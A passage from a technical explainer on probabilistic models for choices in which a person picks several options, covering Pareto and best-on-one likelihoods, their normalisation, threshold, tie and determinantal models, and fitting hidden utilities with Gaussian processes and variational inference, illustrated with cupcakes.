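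The 2021 paper used two separate factors for each chosen pair, 1 − D(o, v) and 1 − D(v, o). Multiplying them treats the two directions of dominance as independent, although they cannot both occur. For two equally good cupcakes and one utility, each single pick gets probability 1/2 and the joint pick gets 1/4, so the probabilities add up to 5/4 instead of 1. The later factor removes this error.

For a rejected option v, the probability that a particular chosen option o fails to dominate it is 1 − D(o, v). Multiplying over all the chosen options gives the probability that they all fail. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds:

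$$1-\prod_{o\in C(A)}\big(1-D(o,v)\big)$$

The Pareto likelihood multiplies one factor for each pair of chosen options by one factor for each rejected option:

$$p(C(A),A\mid u)=\prod_{\{o,v\}\subseteq C(A)}\big(1-D(o,v)-D(v,o)\big)\ \prod_{v\in R(A)}\Big(1-\prod_{o\in C(A)}\big(1-D(o,v)\big)\Big)$$

If Alice picks three options out of five, for example, the likelihood has three factors for the chosen pairs and two for the rejected options. The learner multiplies the likelihoods across plates, treating the errors on different plates as independent.

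### A choice that contains a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues illustrate the likelihood with four options:

| Option | Utility 1 | Utility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Alice picks options 1 and 2 from {1, 2, 3}, but only option 1 from {1, 2, 4}. Her first choice follows the Pareto rule, but her second breaks it by rejecting option 2, which neither option 1 nor option 4 dominates. Options 1 and 2 have similar utilities, so she could easily misjudge them.

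No utilities could explain both choices without an error. If we remove the rejected option 3 from the first set, she should choose both 1 and 2 from {1, 2}, but if we remove the rejected option 4 from the second, she should choose only 1 from the same pair. This argument uses only the Chernoff and Aizerman conditions, so switching to the best-on-one rule would not help.

With σ = 1, the probabilities of dominance are:

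| Comparison | Calculation | D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | Φ(0.1) × Φ(−0.2) | 0.227 |
| 2 over 1 | Φ(−0.1) × Φ(0.2) | 0.267 |
| 1 over 3 | Φ(1.2) × Φ(1) | 0.745 |
| 2 over 3 | Φ(1.1) × Φ(1.2) | 0.765 |
| 1 over 4 | Φ(0.7) × Φ(0.5) | 0.524 |

In the first choice, the chosen pair contributes 1 − 0.227 − 0.267 = 0.506. Option 1 fails to dominate option 3 with probability 0.255, and option 2 fails to with probability 0.235, so the rejection of option 3 contributes 1 − 0.255 × 0.235 = 0.940. The likelihood is 0.506 × 0.940, or about 0.48.

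In the second choice, the person picks only option 1, so there is no pair of chosen options to compare. Option 1 has to dominate both rejected options, so the likelihood of this choice is 0.227 × 0.524, or about 0.12. The likelihood of the two choices together is 0.057.

As σ shrinks towards 0, the likelihood turns back into the error-free one, so the first choice approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.

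| σ | First choice | Second choice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

More noise makes this mistake more likely only up to a point. For these utilities, the likelihood of both choices peaks at about 0.086 when σ is near 0.35. With more noise, Alice rejects option 4 less reliably, and the second choice requires her to reject it.

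### The best-on-one likelihood

Under the Pareto rule, a person rejects an option only if a single chosen option is better on every utility, whereas under the best-on-one rule, different chosen options can beat it on different utilities. For example, the rich cupcake beats the balanced one on taste, and the airy cupcake beats it on softness.

Benavoli and Azzimonti keep the factor for chosen pairs and change only the factor for rejected options. The probability that v beats every chosen option on utility i is a product of Φ terms. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that v is not the best on that utility, and v has to fall short on all of them:

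$$\prod_{v\in R(A)}\ \prod_{i=1}^{d}\left(1-\prod_{o\in C(A)}\Phi\left(\frac{u_i(v)-u_i(o)}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

If Alice picks only one option, this expression reduces to the Pareto version, because 1 − Φ(z) equals Φ(−z). If she picks everything, there are no rejected options and the two likelihoods are again equal. Since she picks either one or both options from a pair, a learner that only asks her about pairs cannot tell which rule she follows. It needs a set in which she picks at least two options and rejects at least one.

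In Benavoli and Azzimonti's example of such a set, option X has utilities (0.2, −1.5) and option Y has (−1.5, 0.2), so each is good on one utility. Option M is middling, with (−1, −1), and option L is low, with (−2, −2). Alice picks X and Y from both {X, Y, M} and {X, Y, L}. Both choices follow the best-on-one rule. Under the Pareto rule she should also have kept M, because X is worse than M on the second utility and Y is worse than M on the first.

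With σ = 1, the factors and likelihoods are:

| | Pareto | Best-on-one |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for keeping both X and Y | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Factor for rejecting M | 0.472 | 0.847 |
| Factor for rejecting L | 0.899 | 0.991 |
| Likelihood of picking X and Y from {X, Y, M} | 0.431 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood of picking X and Y from {X, Y, L} | 0.822 | 0.907 |

For the first set, Benavoli and Azzimonti report a value of 0.43 under the Pareto likelihood and 0.77 under the best-on-one likelihood. Multiplying across both sets gives 0.35 and 0.70, respectively. As σ approaches 0, the Pareto product approaches 0 and the best-on-one product approaches 1.

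The comparison holds the utilities fixed, but a real learner would have to estimate them. A Pareto learner could fit both choices by giving M lower utilities, so that X dominates it, so these two choices alone are not evidence for the best-on-one rule. That evidence would also have to include choices from smaller sets. If Alice also picked M from {M, X} and from {M, Y}, her choices would violate Expansion, and no utilities would fit the Pareto rule without counting at least one choice as an error.

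Benavoli and Azzimonti showed in a simulation that assuming the wrong choice rule distorts the learned utilities. They gave Alice two utilities for butter whose curves cross near the middle of the range, and used the best-on-one rule to generate her choices from 200 sets of three cupcakes. The utilities learned with the Pareto likelihood crossed in the wrong place, while the best-on-one likelihood recovered the correct crossing. They consider the best-on-one likelihood more general because it makes fewer assumptions, but less informative if Alice follows the Pareto rule.

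### Do the probabilities add up to 1?

A person who has to pick at least one option from a set of three has seven possible choices: three single options, three pairs, or all three. A true likelihood would give these seven choices probabilities that add up to 1. The sums below are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the papers.

The Pareto likelihood passes the test for pairs. The probabilities of picking just one option are D(o, v) and D(v, o), and the remaining probability goes to picking both. The best-on-one likelihood also passes, because it equals the Pareto likelihood for pairs.

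With three equally good options and one utility, the Pareto likelihood is the pairwise form again, with its total of 3/4. With two utilities the total is 31/32. D is then 1/4 for every comparison, so the seven choices contribute as follows:

- Each single pick has likelihood 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which gives 6/32 for all three.
- Each pair has likelihood 1/2 × (1 − 3/4 × 3/4) = 7/32, which gives 21/32 for all three.
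- Picking everything has likelihood 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/32.

The missing 1/32 is the probability of a cycle, like the missing quarter in the pairwise form. Each comparison now has three possible results: the first option dominates, the second dominates, or neither does. For three options, every combination of results is consistent with exactly one chosen set, except a cycle, which is consistent with none. The two possible cycles each have probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64, for a total of 1/32.

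The shortfall grows with the number of options and shrinks with the number of utilities:

| Equally good options | One utility | Two utilities | Three utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.755 | 0.928 |

Cycles are rarer when the options differ clearly. In the example with a mistake, the likelihoods for {1, 2, 3} add up to 0.994, so Benavoli and colleagues' 0.48 is very close to a true probability. With four or more options, the formula can also err in the other direction by counting an outcome twice. This happens when each of four options appears to dominate the next in a ring and options on opposite sides of the ring are incomparable, because either opposite pair then passes both tests.

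The best-on-one likelihood has a larger problem. These are the values for every possible choice from {X, Y, M}, with σ = 1:

| Chosen set | Pareto | Best-on-one |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Y | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| M | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| X and Y | 0.431 | 0.775 |
| X and M | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| Y and M | 0.077 | 0.099 |
| X, Y and M | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Total | 0.998 | 1.385 |

Picking X and Y has a value of 0.775 and picking all three has a value of 0.383, so these two values alone add up to more than 1. The excess grows as the noise decreases, and both values approach 1 as σ approaches 0, even though the best-on-one rule allows only picking X and Y.

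The cause is the factor for chosen pairs, which comes unchanged from the Pareto likelihood. It tests only whether the chosen options are incomparable with each other, but the best-on-one rule requires each to be the best at something. Option M passes the weaker test without being the best at anything.

For the four cupcakes from the start, the best-on-one likelihood with no noise gives the value 1 to three different choices: {rich, airy}, {rich, airy, balanced} and {rich, airy, plain}. In the last, Alice takes the plain cupcake and leaves the balanced one, which is better on both utilities. Neither rule allows this choice. Benavoli and colleagues use the same factor for chosen pairs in their 2025 paper on AI safety, so their error-free version also accepts these three choices.

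This helps to explain why the best-on-one likelihood is so permissive. It still worked in the butter simulation because the simulated Alice always followed the best-on-one rule, and the formula gives those choices full credit, but it is much weaker at ruling out utilities under which she should have chosen differently. An exact test would replace the factor for chosen pairs with one that checks whether each chosen option beats everything else in the set on at least one utility.

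### What the wrong total does to the fitted utilities

As with the pairwise form, the total depends on the utilities, so it does not cancel in Bayes' rule. The unnormalised likelihood equals the normalised one multiplied by the total for each set Alice sees. The learner therefore favours utilities with large totals, whatever she chose.

This biases the Pareto likelihood against utilities that are close together. If Alice has two utilities and chooses from 100 sets of three equally good options, the total for the true hypothesis is 31/32 for each set. Over all 100 sets, this disadvantages the true hypothesis by a factor of about 24 relative to a hypothesis whose total is 1. With one utility, the factor is about 3 trillion.

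The best-on-one likelihood is biased the opposite way, in favour of options like M. Suppose a learner knows the utilities of X and Y but is unsure whether a third option is middling, with utilities (−1, −1), or low, with (−2, −2). Alice sees the three options ten times and picks X and Y each time. Her rejections of the third option are evidence that it is low.

| | Third option is middling | Third option is low |
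|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of picking X and Y | 0.775 | 0.907 |
| Total over all seven choices | 1.385 | 1.090 |
| Likelihood divided by total | 0.559 | 0.832 |

Without normalisation, each pick multiplies the odds in favour of "low" by 1.17, so ten picks multiply them by about 5. Normalising, by dividing by the total, raises the factor to 1.49 for each pick and about 53 for ten. The unnormalised learner is too slow to conclude that the third option is poor, because it gives the "middling" hypothesis too high a likelihood both when Alice rejects the option and when she keeps it.

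The totals could also bias a comparison between models with different numbers of utilities. For ten similar options, the Pareto total is 0.755 with two utilities and 0.928 with three, which gives the three-utility model an advantage unrelated to how well it explains Alice's choices.

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one but does not correct a wrong rule. For the Pareto likelihood on three options, division again corresponds to assuming that Alice starts over after a cycle. The normalised best-on-one likelihood would still give a high probability to keeping M.

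### When normalising is affordable

A set of n options has 2ⁿ − 1 possible chosen sets, and the learner has to evaluate the likelihood for each of them every time it tries new utilities.

| Options in the set | Possible chosen sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Sets of three to five options require little extra computation. The butter simulation has 200 sets of three, so one full pass would take 1,400 evaluations. The Pareto likelihood for three options does not need the full sum, because its total is 1 minus the probabilities of the two cycles.

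Sets of ten are harder to normalise. One of Benavoli and colleagues' benchmarks contains 40,960 of them, and normalising each one once would take about 42 million evaluations. They fit their model with 5,000 iterations, so computing the sum exactly at every iteration would take around 200 billion evaluations. For sets of 20, a single choice would take about a million evaluations per iteration. Their tests on five real datasets are unaffected because they used only pairs.

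Someone who can choose Alice's questions can keep the sets small. Benavoli and colleagues note that pairs require the least computation, while larger sets provide more information per question. But choices from pairs cannot distinguish between the two rules, so sets of three or four are a reasonable compromise if it is unclear which rule applies.

Choices from small sets can also replace a choice from a large one, thanks to a property called path independence. If Alice divides a plate in two, chooses from each part and then chooses again from everything she kept, she ends up with the same cupcakes as if she had chosen from the whole plate. Stewart notes that this property, which the economist Charles Plott introduced, is equivalent to Chernoff and Aizerman together, so both rules have it. Alice could therefore divide twenty cupcakes among five plates of four. If she kept two from each, she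 would make her final choice from ten. Normalising all six choices would take 1,098 evaluations instead of more than a million. The shortcut is exact only if she makes no errors, since a cupcake she wrongly rejects in the first round never reaches the second.

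## Other probability models for picking several options

Under the Pareto and best-on-one rules, Alice keeps several cupcakes because her utilities conflict. Separate probability models cover the cases where she keeps two cupcakes because both are good enough, because she can't tell them apart, or because she likes having them together.

To compare them, suppose Alice sees cupcakes a, b and c, picks a and b, and leaves c.

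### A bar that each option must pass

In a threshold model, Alice accepts every cupcake whose noisy utility passes a bar t. With logistic noise, she accepts x with probability

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-t)}}$$

She judges each cupcake separately, so the probability of a chosen set is a product:

$$P(C(A))=\prod_{x\in C(A)}p(x)\prod_{x\in R(A)}\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

If a, b and c have utilities 2, 1 and 0 and the bar is 0.5, Alice accepts them with probabilities 0.82, 0.62 and 0.38. She picks exactly a and b with probability 0.82 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.32, where the last factor is the probability that she rejects c. The probabilities of all the possible sets add up to 1 if Alice may also take nothing. If she has to take something, the learner divides each remaining set's probability by 1 minus the probability of taking nothing. The probability of taking nothing is a single product, even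 for a plate of twenty.

Under this model, a and b are probably above the bar and c below it, so both are probably better than c. We can't tell from the joint pick which of a and b is better. The earlier objection from Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier was that each decision ignores the rest of the plate. To test whether Alice decides this way, the baker can add a cupcake that is better than a and b in every way. Alice should still take a and b under a threshold model, but drop both under the Pareto rule.

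In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, the economist Gerasimou (2021) measured how often people pick several options. He showed 138 people every set of two, three or four from six bundles of gift cards, each worth £20, and let them pick as many as they liked. The computer later drew one set at random for payment. Participants who had picked only some of that set then chose one bundle to keep, and lost money if it wasn't among their earlier picks. Those who had picked everything received a random bundle.

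The table compares his results with a simple error-free threshold, under which a person finds three of the six bundles acceptable and takes one bundle if none of those shown is acceptable.

| Bundles shown | | Picks 1 | Picks 2 | Picks 3 | Picks 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Observed | 84% | 16% | | |
| 2 | Threshold | 80% | 20% | | |
| 3 | Observed | 46% | 47% | 7% | |
| 3 | Threshold | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
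| 4 | Observed | 29% | 41% | 27% | 3% |
| 4 | Threshold | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The match is close for sets of two and three, but counts don't show whether people accepted the same bundles each time. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) adds a second group of participants and looks at individual choices. Models of stable preferences explained the choices of 56% of people well. Another 10% seemed either to take anything good enough or to like leaving the choice to chance.

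### Differences too small to notice

In 1956 Luce proposed that a person prefers x to y only if the difference is large enough to notice:

$$x \succ y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(x)>u(y)+\delta$$

The threshold δ is the just noticeable difference. With δ = 1 and utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, Alice can't tell the first cupcake from the second or the second from the third, but she prefers the third to the first. Unlike equal utility, then, "no noticeable difference" isn't transitive.

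On a larger plate, Alice could pick every cupcake that isn't noticeably worse than another. Picking a and b then means that their utilities are within δ of each other and that c is more than δ below the better of the two. So c is worse than both, but not necessarily noticeably worse than the second-best. For example, if δ = 1 and the utilities of a, b and c are 2, 1.2 and 0.7, she would pick both cupcakes from {b, c}.

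A Pareto learner could easily infer several conflicting utilities from these choices, even though the person has only one. Noticeable preferences are transitive, so choices made this way satisfy the Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman conditions, and the Pareto rule can reproduce them with enough utilities.

Benavoli and Azzimonti applied Luce's rule to the 19 questions about room temperature. This time Alice could answer that she noticed no difference, and she did so for 15 against 19 degrees and 19 against 21, the two pairs she had got wrong when she had to pick a winner. The learner assigned a very high probability to her preferring 20 degrees to 18, although no question had included 18.

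Luce's rule makes no allowance for errors, but two later models of ties do. Let g be the utility gap u(x) − u(y). Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, adds logistic noise to the gap and keeps the threshold:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-g}}$$

A tie has whatever probability is left after a win for x or for y. Davidson's model, from 1970, gives the tie its own weight ν:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu}$$

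In the table, both models give equally good options a one-third chance of a tie.

| Gap | Rao–Kupper: win | Tie | Loss | Davidson: win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.269 | 0.155 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |

Ties remain more common at large gaps in Davidson's model than in Rao and Kupper's. If a learner discards the ties, the remaining answers in Davidson's model follow the ordinary logistic rule, so the learner loses data but still finds the right gaps. In Rao and Kupper's model, discarding ties would make a true gap of 1 look like 1.31.

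### Why people flip a coin over a kidney

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these explanations on the same answers. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, knowing each patient's age, weekly drinks and number of dependents. They could also flip a coin, the closest equivalent to picking both. For each of the 106 people who flipped at least once, the researchers fitted each model to 20 of the person's answers and tested it on 20 others.

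| When the person flips a coin | People for whom it predicted best | Typical probability of a test answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities are close (Davidson's form) | 29 | 0.43 |
| Both patients are above a bar | 22 | 0.44 |
| Utilities are far apart | 11 | 0.41 |
| Both patients are below a bar | 8 | 0.41 |
| Neither patient dominates | 0 | 0.39 |

A neural network did best for 30 people but was typically worse than guessing, which gives 0.33. A standard logit model or random choice best fitted the other six. No single reason for flipping fits everyone, and with only 20 test answers per person, some of the wins are probably luck. The result for dominance is also limited, because McElfresh and colleagues used one utility for each listed feature, whereas the Pareto likelihood can learn utilities that combine features.

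In one of their examples, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Most people flipped a coin if they could, but when they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less. The coin flips are hard to explain by either conflict or a failure to notice the difference. People saw the difference and agreed on which patient it favored, but apparently thought it too small to decide who got the kidney.

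A pilot study suggests that such leanings are common. Among people who had to choose, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. Among people who could flip a coin, 62% of answers went to that patient, 8% to the other and 30% to the coin. If the two groups had the same views, about 71% of the coin flips came from people who leaned towards the more popular patient. A learner that counts each flip as half a vote for each patient would miss this leaning.

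### Utilities for whole sets

Alice may also value a and b as a pair. A subset-utility model gives every possible chosen set C a utility V(C), and applies the softmax rule to sets instead of single options:

$$V(C)=\sum_{x\in C}v(x)+W(C),\qquad P(C)=\frac{e^{V(C)}}{\sum_{B\subseteq A}e^{V(B)}}$$

Here v(x) is the value of x alone, and W(C) is a correction for how well the options in C go together. If every correction is zero, this is the threshold model, with v(x) as the distance of x above the threshold.

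*A Discrete Choice Model for Subset Selection* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) allows corrections for only a limited number of subsets, because there are too many to learn a separate correction for each. Suppose a, b and c each have a value of −1, so Alice would take any one of them only 27% of the time if it were offered alone. If the pair {a, b} has a correction of 4, she picks exactly that pair 75% of the time. Her choice then isn't evidence about whether a or b is better than c, because all three have the same value on their own.

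Determinantal models calculate the corrections from how similar the options are. Each option has a quality q, each pair has a similarity S between 0 and 1, and the matrix L has entries q_i S_ij q_j. The probability of a chosen set is

$$P(C)=\frac{\det(L_C)}{\det(I+L)}$$

where L_C contains only the rows and columns for the chosen options, and I is the identity matrix. For two options, the numerator is q₁²q₂²(1 − S₁₂²), so near-duplicates rarely appear together. The denominator replaces the sum over all subsets. For a plate of twenty, the learner computes one determinant instead of adding up about a million terms.

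Suppose all three cupcakes have q² = 2, a and c have a similarity of 0.9, and b resembles neither. Alice picks {a, b} with probability 0.23 and {a, c} with probability 0.04. If she picks {a, b}, she may have left out c only because it is almost the same as a. Under a limit of discernment, by contrast, she is most likely to keep two cupcakes together when they are alike in every way.

*An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection* (Aarts, Shmoys and Coy, 2023) proves that this family connects two models described earlier: it becomes the threshold model with logistic noise when the options have no similarity, and the softmax rule with an extra option to take nothing when they are all perfectly similar. But the family's corrections can never be positive, so it can't represent options that are worth more together, such as a toothbrush and toothpaste. The paper also reports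 the expected negative dependence in real data, but those data recorded which radio messages reached a receiver, so they are not evidence about how people choose.

### Four possible answers to a pair

A learner could also ask Alice why she kept both. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person comparing two options say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The aim is to train AI agents that have conflicting goals, such as speed and safety in driving, from people's comparisons of the agents' behaviour.

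They require "equal" to be the most likely answer when all the utilities match, and "incomparable" when each option is far better on some utility. Their model applies softmax to four scores. If g_i is the gap on utility i and ḡ is the average gap, the scores are:

- First is better: half the sum of the gaps.
- Second is better: minus half the sum of the gaps.
- Equal: a constant α.
- Incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(g_i-\bar g)^2}+\beta$, which grows as the gaps diverge.

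With a single utility and no "incomparable" answer, this model reduces to Davidson's model. The table applies the general model to the cupcakes with two utilities, taste and softness, using α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1.

| Pair | Gaps | First | Second | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced against plain | (1, 1) | 0.474 | 0.064 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| Two identical cupcakes | (0, 0) | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.355 | 0.215 |
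| Rich against airy | (3, −3) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.950 |

In this model, two options can conflict even when one dominates the other. With gaps of (5, 0.5), the first cupcake is better on both utilities, but "incomparable" still has probability 0.58 because one gap is much larger than the other.

Drago and colleagues also prove that answers can't separate γ from the size of the conflict. Gaps of (7.25, −1.75) with γ = 0.5 give the same four probabilities as gaps of (5, 0.5) with γ = 1. The first cupcake dominates only in the second case, so even unlimited answers about this pair could not show whether it dominates. With three or more utilities, infinitely many other sets of utilities fit equally well. The paper's only worked example is a simulated grid world, so it is unknown how well the model fits human answers.

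### One choice, several conclusions

The table shows what each model implies when Alice picks a and b and rejects c. The first three rows assume she makes no errors.

| Model | a and b | c | Possible picks from {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto rule | Each is better on some utility | Worse than a or b on every utility | b, or both |
| Threshold | Both pass the bar | Fails the bar, so worse than both | b |
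| Limit of discernment | Too close to tell apart | Worse than both, noticeably so for at least one | b, or both |
| Subset utility | May go well together | May be as good as either | Any |
| Determinantal | Probably not near-duplicates | May be as good as either, but similar to one | Any |

The four-answer model covers only pairs. If Alice kept both a and b from a plate of two, the model would not determine whether she found them equal or incomparable until she said which.

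A follow-up plate of {b, c} would rule out some of these explanations. If Alice keeps both, an error-free threshold is wrong. If she takes only c, the Pareto rule and the limit of discernment are wrong too.

### Telling indifference from incomparability

Even if we learn that a and b conflict, Alice may still be able to compare them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether the shopper finds them exactly equal or can't rank them.

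Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell these cases apart. Suppose Alice keeps both a and b. The baker then improves a slightly to make a+, which she prefers to a. If a and b were equally good, she would also prefer a+ to b. So if she still keeps both a+ and b, then a and b were not equally good.

With noisy answers, the learner can compare how often a+ beats a with how often it beats b. If a and b have the same single utility, the two rates should be equal. Let a be the rich cupcake, b the airy one, and a+ the rich one with 1 added to both its utilities. In the four-answer model with the values above, a+ beats a 47% of the time but beats b only 4% of the time.

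However, a limit of discernment can produce the same result with one utility. If δ = 1 and a, b and a+ have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1.2, Alice notices that a+ is better than a, but can't tell b from either. We can test this explanation by making a second noticeable improvement, to a+. The two improvements together raise the utility by more than 2δ, so b can't be within δ of both the original and the final version. If Alice still keeps b alongside each of the three versions, a single utility with a fixed δ can't explain her choices.

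*Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) gives a more general criterion based only on choices. Alice is indifferent between a and b if she treats them as interchangeable in every set, and indecisive if she treats them differently when some other option is available. For instance, she might take only a from {a, c} but both from {b, c}. In the small-improvement test, the improved cupcake a+ plays the role of c. Either a conflict of values or a limit of discernment can cause this pattern, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between them.

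The criterion is also better at detecting indecision than at proving indifference. If Alice can't compare two cupcakes, but both relate to every other cupcake in the same way, she counts as indifferent between them. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that assuming this never happens places no extra restriction on her choices, so choices alone can't test the assumption.

In Gerasimou's *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, participants chose from enough overlapping sets that both indifference and indecision could be detected. A single ranking with ties best explained the choices of 35% of people, and preferences with some incomparable options best explained those of 21%. Nearly two thirds of that 21% showed indifference between some bundles and indecision between others. Half of all participants could postpone a choice for a small expected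 cost. They took everything on offer 6.9% of the time, while those who had to pick did so 8.5% of the time, so some people probably take everything because they would rather not decide yet.

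## Fitting the hidden utilities to data

To fit a model, the learner has to infer the utilities that could explain Alice's choices. Benavoli and colleagues built a program for this, ChoiceGP, which combines the Pareto likelihood with a Gaussian process prior on each hidden utility.

### What the prior assumes

A Gaussian process gives the utilities of any list of cupcakes a joint normal distribution. ChoiceGP sets the mean to zero, so all cupcakes have the same expected utility before Alice makes any choices. A function called the kernel then determines how closely the utilities of two cupcakes are related. ChoiceGP uses the squared-exponential kernel, which for a single feature is

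$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The lengthscale ℓ controls how different two cupcakes must be before their utilities become nearly unrelated. With ℓ = 0.2, the utilities of cupcakes with 0.4 and 0.45 butter have a correlation of 0.97, while those of cupcakes with 0 and 0.5 butter have a correlation of 0.04. Knowing Alice's utilities for 0.4 and 0.5 butter exactly would reduce the standard deviation of her utility for 0.45 from 1 to 0.04, but would reduce it for 0.9 only to 0.98.

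This prior assumes that utility changes smoothly and equally fast across the whole range, but not that more butter is better or that utility has a single peak. If cupcakes collapsed above 0.7 butter, Alice's utility would drop suddenly there, and the fitted curve would spread that drop over neighbouring amounts. The Matérn kernel in *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* allows rougher curves.

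When options have several features, each feature gets its own lengthscale, and a feature with a very long lengthscale hardly affects the utility. After putting the features on a common scale, Benavoli and Azzimonti estimated lengthscales for the trips between Montreal and Toronto of 0.70 for cost, 1.57 for time in the vehicle, 1.70 for time outside it and 0.26 for frequency. The curved utility was therefore most sensitive to frequency, which had been given almost no weight in the weighted sum. One possible reason is that the survey records the car's frequency as 0, so a curved function can use frequency to distinguish the car from the other options.

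ChoiceGP gives each utility an independent Gaussian process. It fixes the prior spread of the utilities at 1 and learns the noise scale σ, since choices can't separate the two.

### Why the posterior has no formula

If Alice could report her utilities as numbers with normally distributed errors, the posterior would also be normal, and the learner could calculate it exactly with matrix algebra. When she reports choices instead, the posterior is no longer normal. For pairwise choices with one utility and the probit likelihood, it is still a known distribution, the skew Gaussian process, which is an asymmetric generalization of the Gaussian process. For the Pareto likelihood with several utilities, the posterior is neither a Gaussian process nor a skew Gaussian process.

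The denominator in Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it averages the likelihood over all possible utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti's butter simulation used 60 amounts of butter with two utilities for each, so the average is an integral over 120 unknown numbers.

The posterior can also have more than one peak. Suppose Alice keeps both cupcakes from a plate of two, and the learner uses two utilities with σ = 1. The likelihood depends on the gaps between the cupcakes on each utility:

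| Gap on utility 1 | Gap on utility 2 | Likelihood of keeping both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 |

The first two rows describe the same person with the names of her utilities swapped. The choices don't determine which utility is number 1, so swapping the names in any explanation gives another that fits equally well. Three utilities have six equivalent labellings, and five have 120. Statisticians call this the label-switching problem.

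### Why the Laplace approximation fails

The Laplace approximation is a common shortcut for posteriors without a formula. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. It works well when the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction, as it does for pairwise choices with one utility and probit errors.

The Pareto likelihood doesn't have this property. In the example above, both gaps are zero at the point halfway between the twin explanations. From there, the likelihood falls if both gaps grow in the same direction and rises if they grow in opposite directions, so the surface is a saddle. No normal distribution has that shape, so Benavoli and colleagues rule out the Laplace approximation for this model.

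Averaging over the whole posterior would not help with interpretation either, because the twins cancel out. The average gap on each utility is exactly zero, even though Alice's choice shows that the cupcakes probably differ. It is more useful to describe only one of the twins, which loses no information because both make the same predictions.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. ChoiceGP uses normal distributions. For each candidate distribution q, it calculates a score:

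$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{choices}\mid u)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

The first term is high if utilities drawn from q explain Alice's choices well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior p(u), so it penalises complicated explanations. The score equals the logarithm of the unknown denominator minus the divergence between q and the true posterior. The denominator doesn't depend on q, so the q with the highest score is the closest to the posterior, and the learner never has to calculate the integral.

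The fitting proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the single most probable set of utilities.
2. Calculate how the score would change with small changes to the means and variances of q, the lengthscales and σ.
3. Adjust them all slightly in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 iterations.

The result represents only one of the twin explanations. It is still an approximation, because the region around a single peak may not have the symmetrical shape of a normal distribution.

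ChoiceGP also simplifies the covariance of q. For one utility and 60 cupcakes, a full covariance matrix contains 1,830 separate numbers, but ChoiceGP adjusts only 60 and derives the rest from the kernel. Benavoli and Azzimonti later added parameters for correlations between different utilities, which matter because the choices constrain the utilities jointly. In the butter simulation, for example, the two curves varied from one posterior sample to the next but always crossed near the middle of the range.

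The 2021 paper used variational inference only to set the kernel's parameters, then sampled the utilities using elliptical slice sampling. Each step mixes the current utilities with a new draw from the prior and keeps a mixture that explains the choices well enough. This avoids approximating the posterior as a normal distribution.

### Predicting the next choice

To predict what Alice will take from a new plate, the learner draws many sets of utilities from the approximate posterior. For each draw, the Gaussian process extends the utilities from the cupcakes she has seen to the new ones. The learner then uses the likelihood to calculate the probability of each possible choice, and averages these probabilities over the draws.

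Here is an invented example with three draws for a plate of two new cupcakes, x and y, again with two utilities and σ = 1:

| Draw | Gaps, x minus y | Only x | Only y | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
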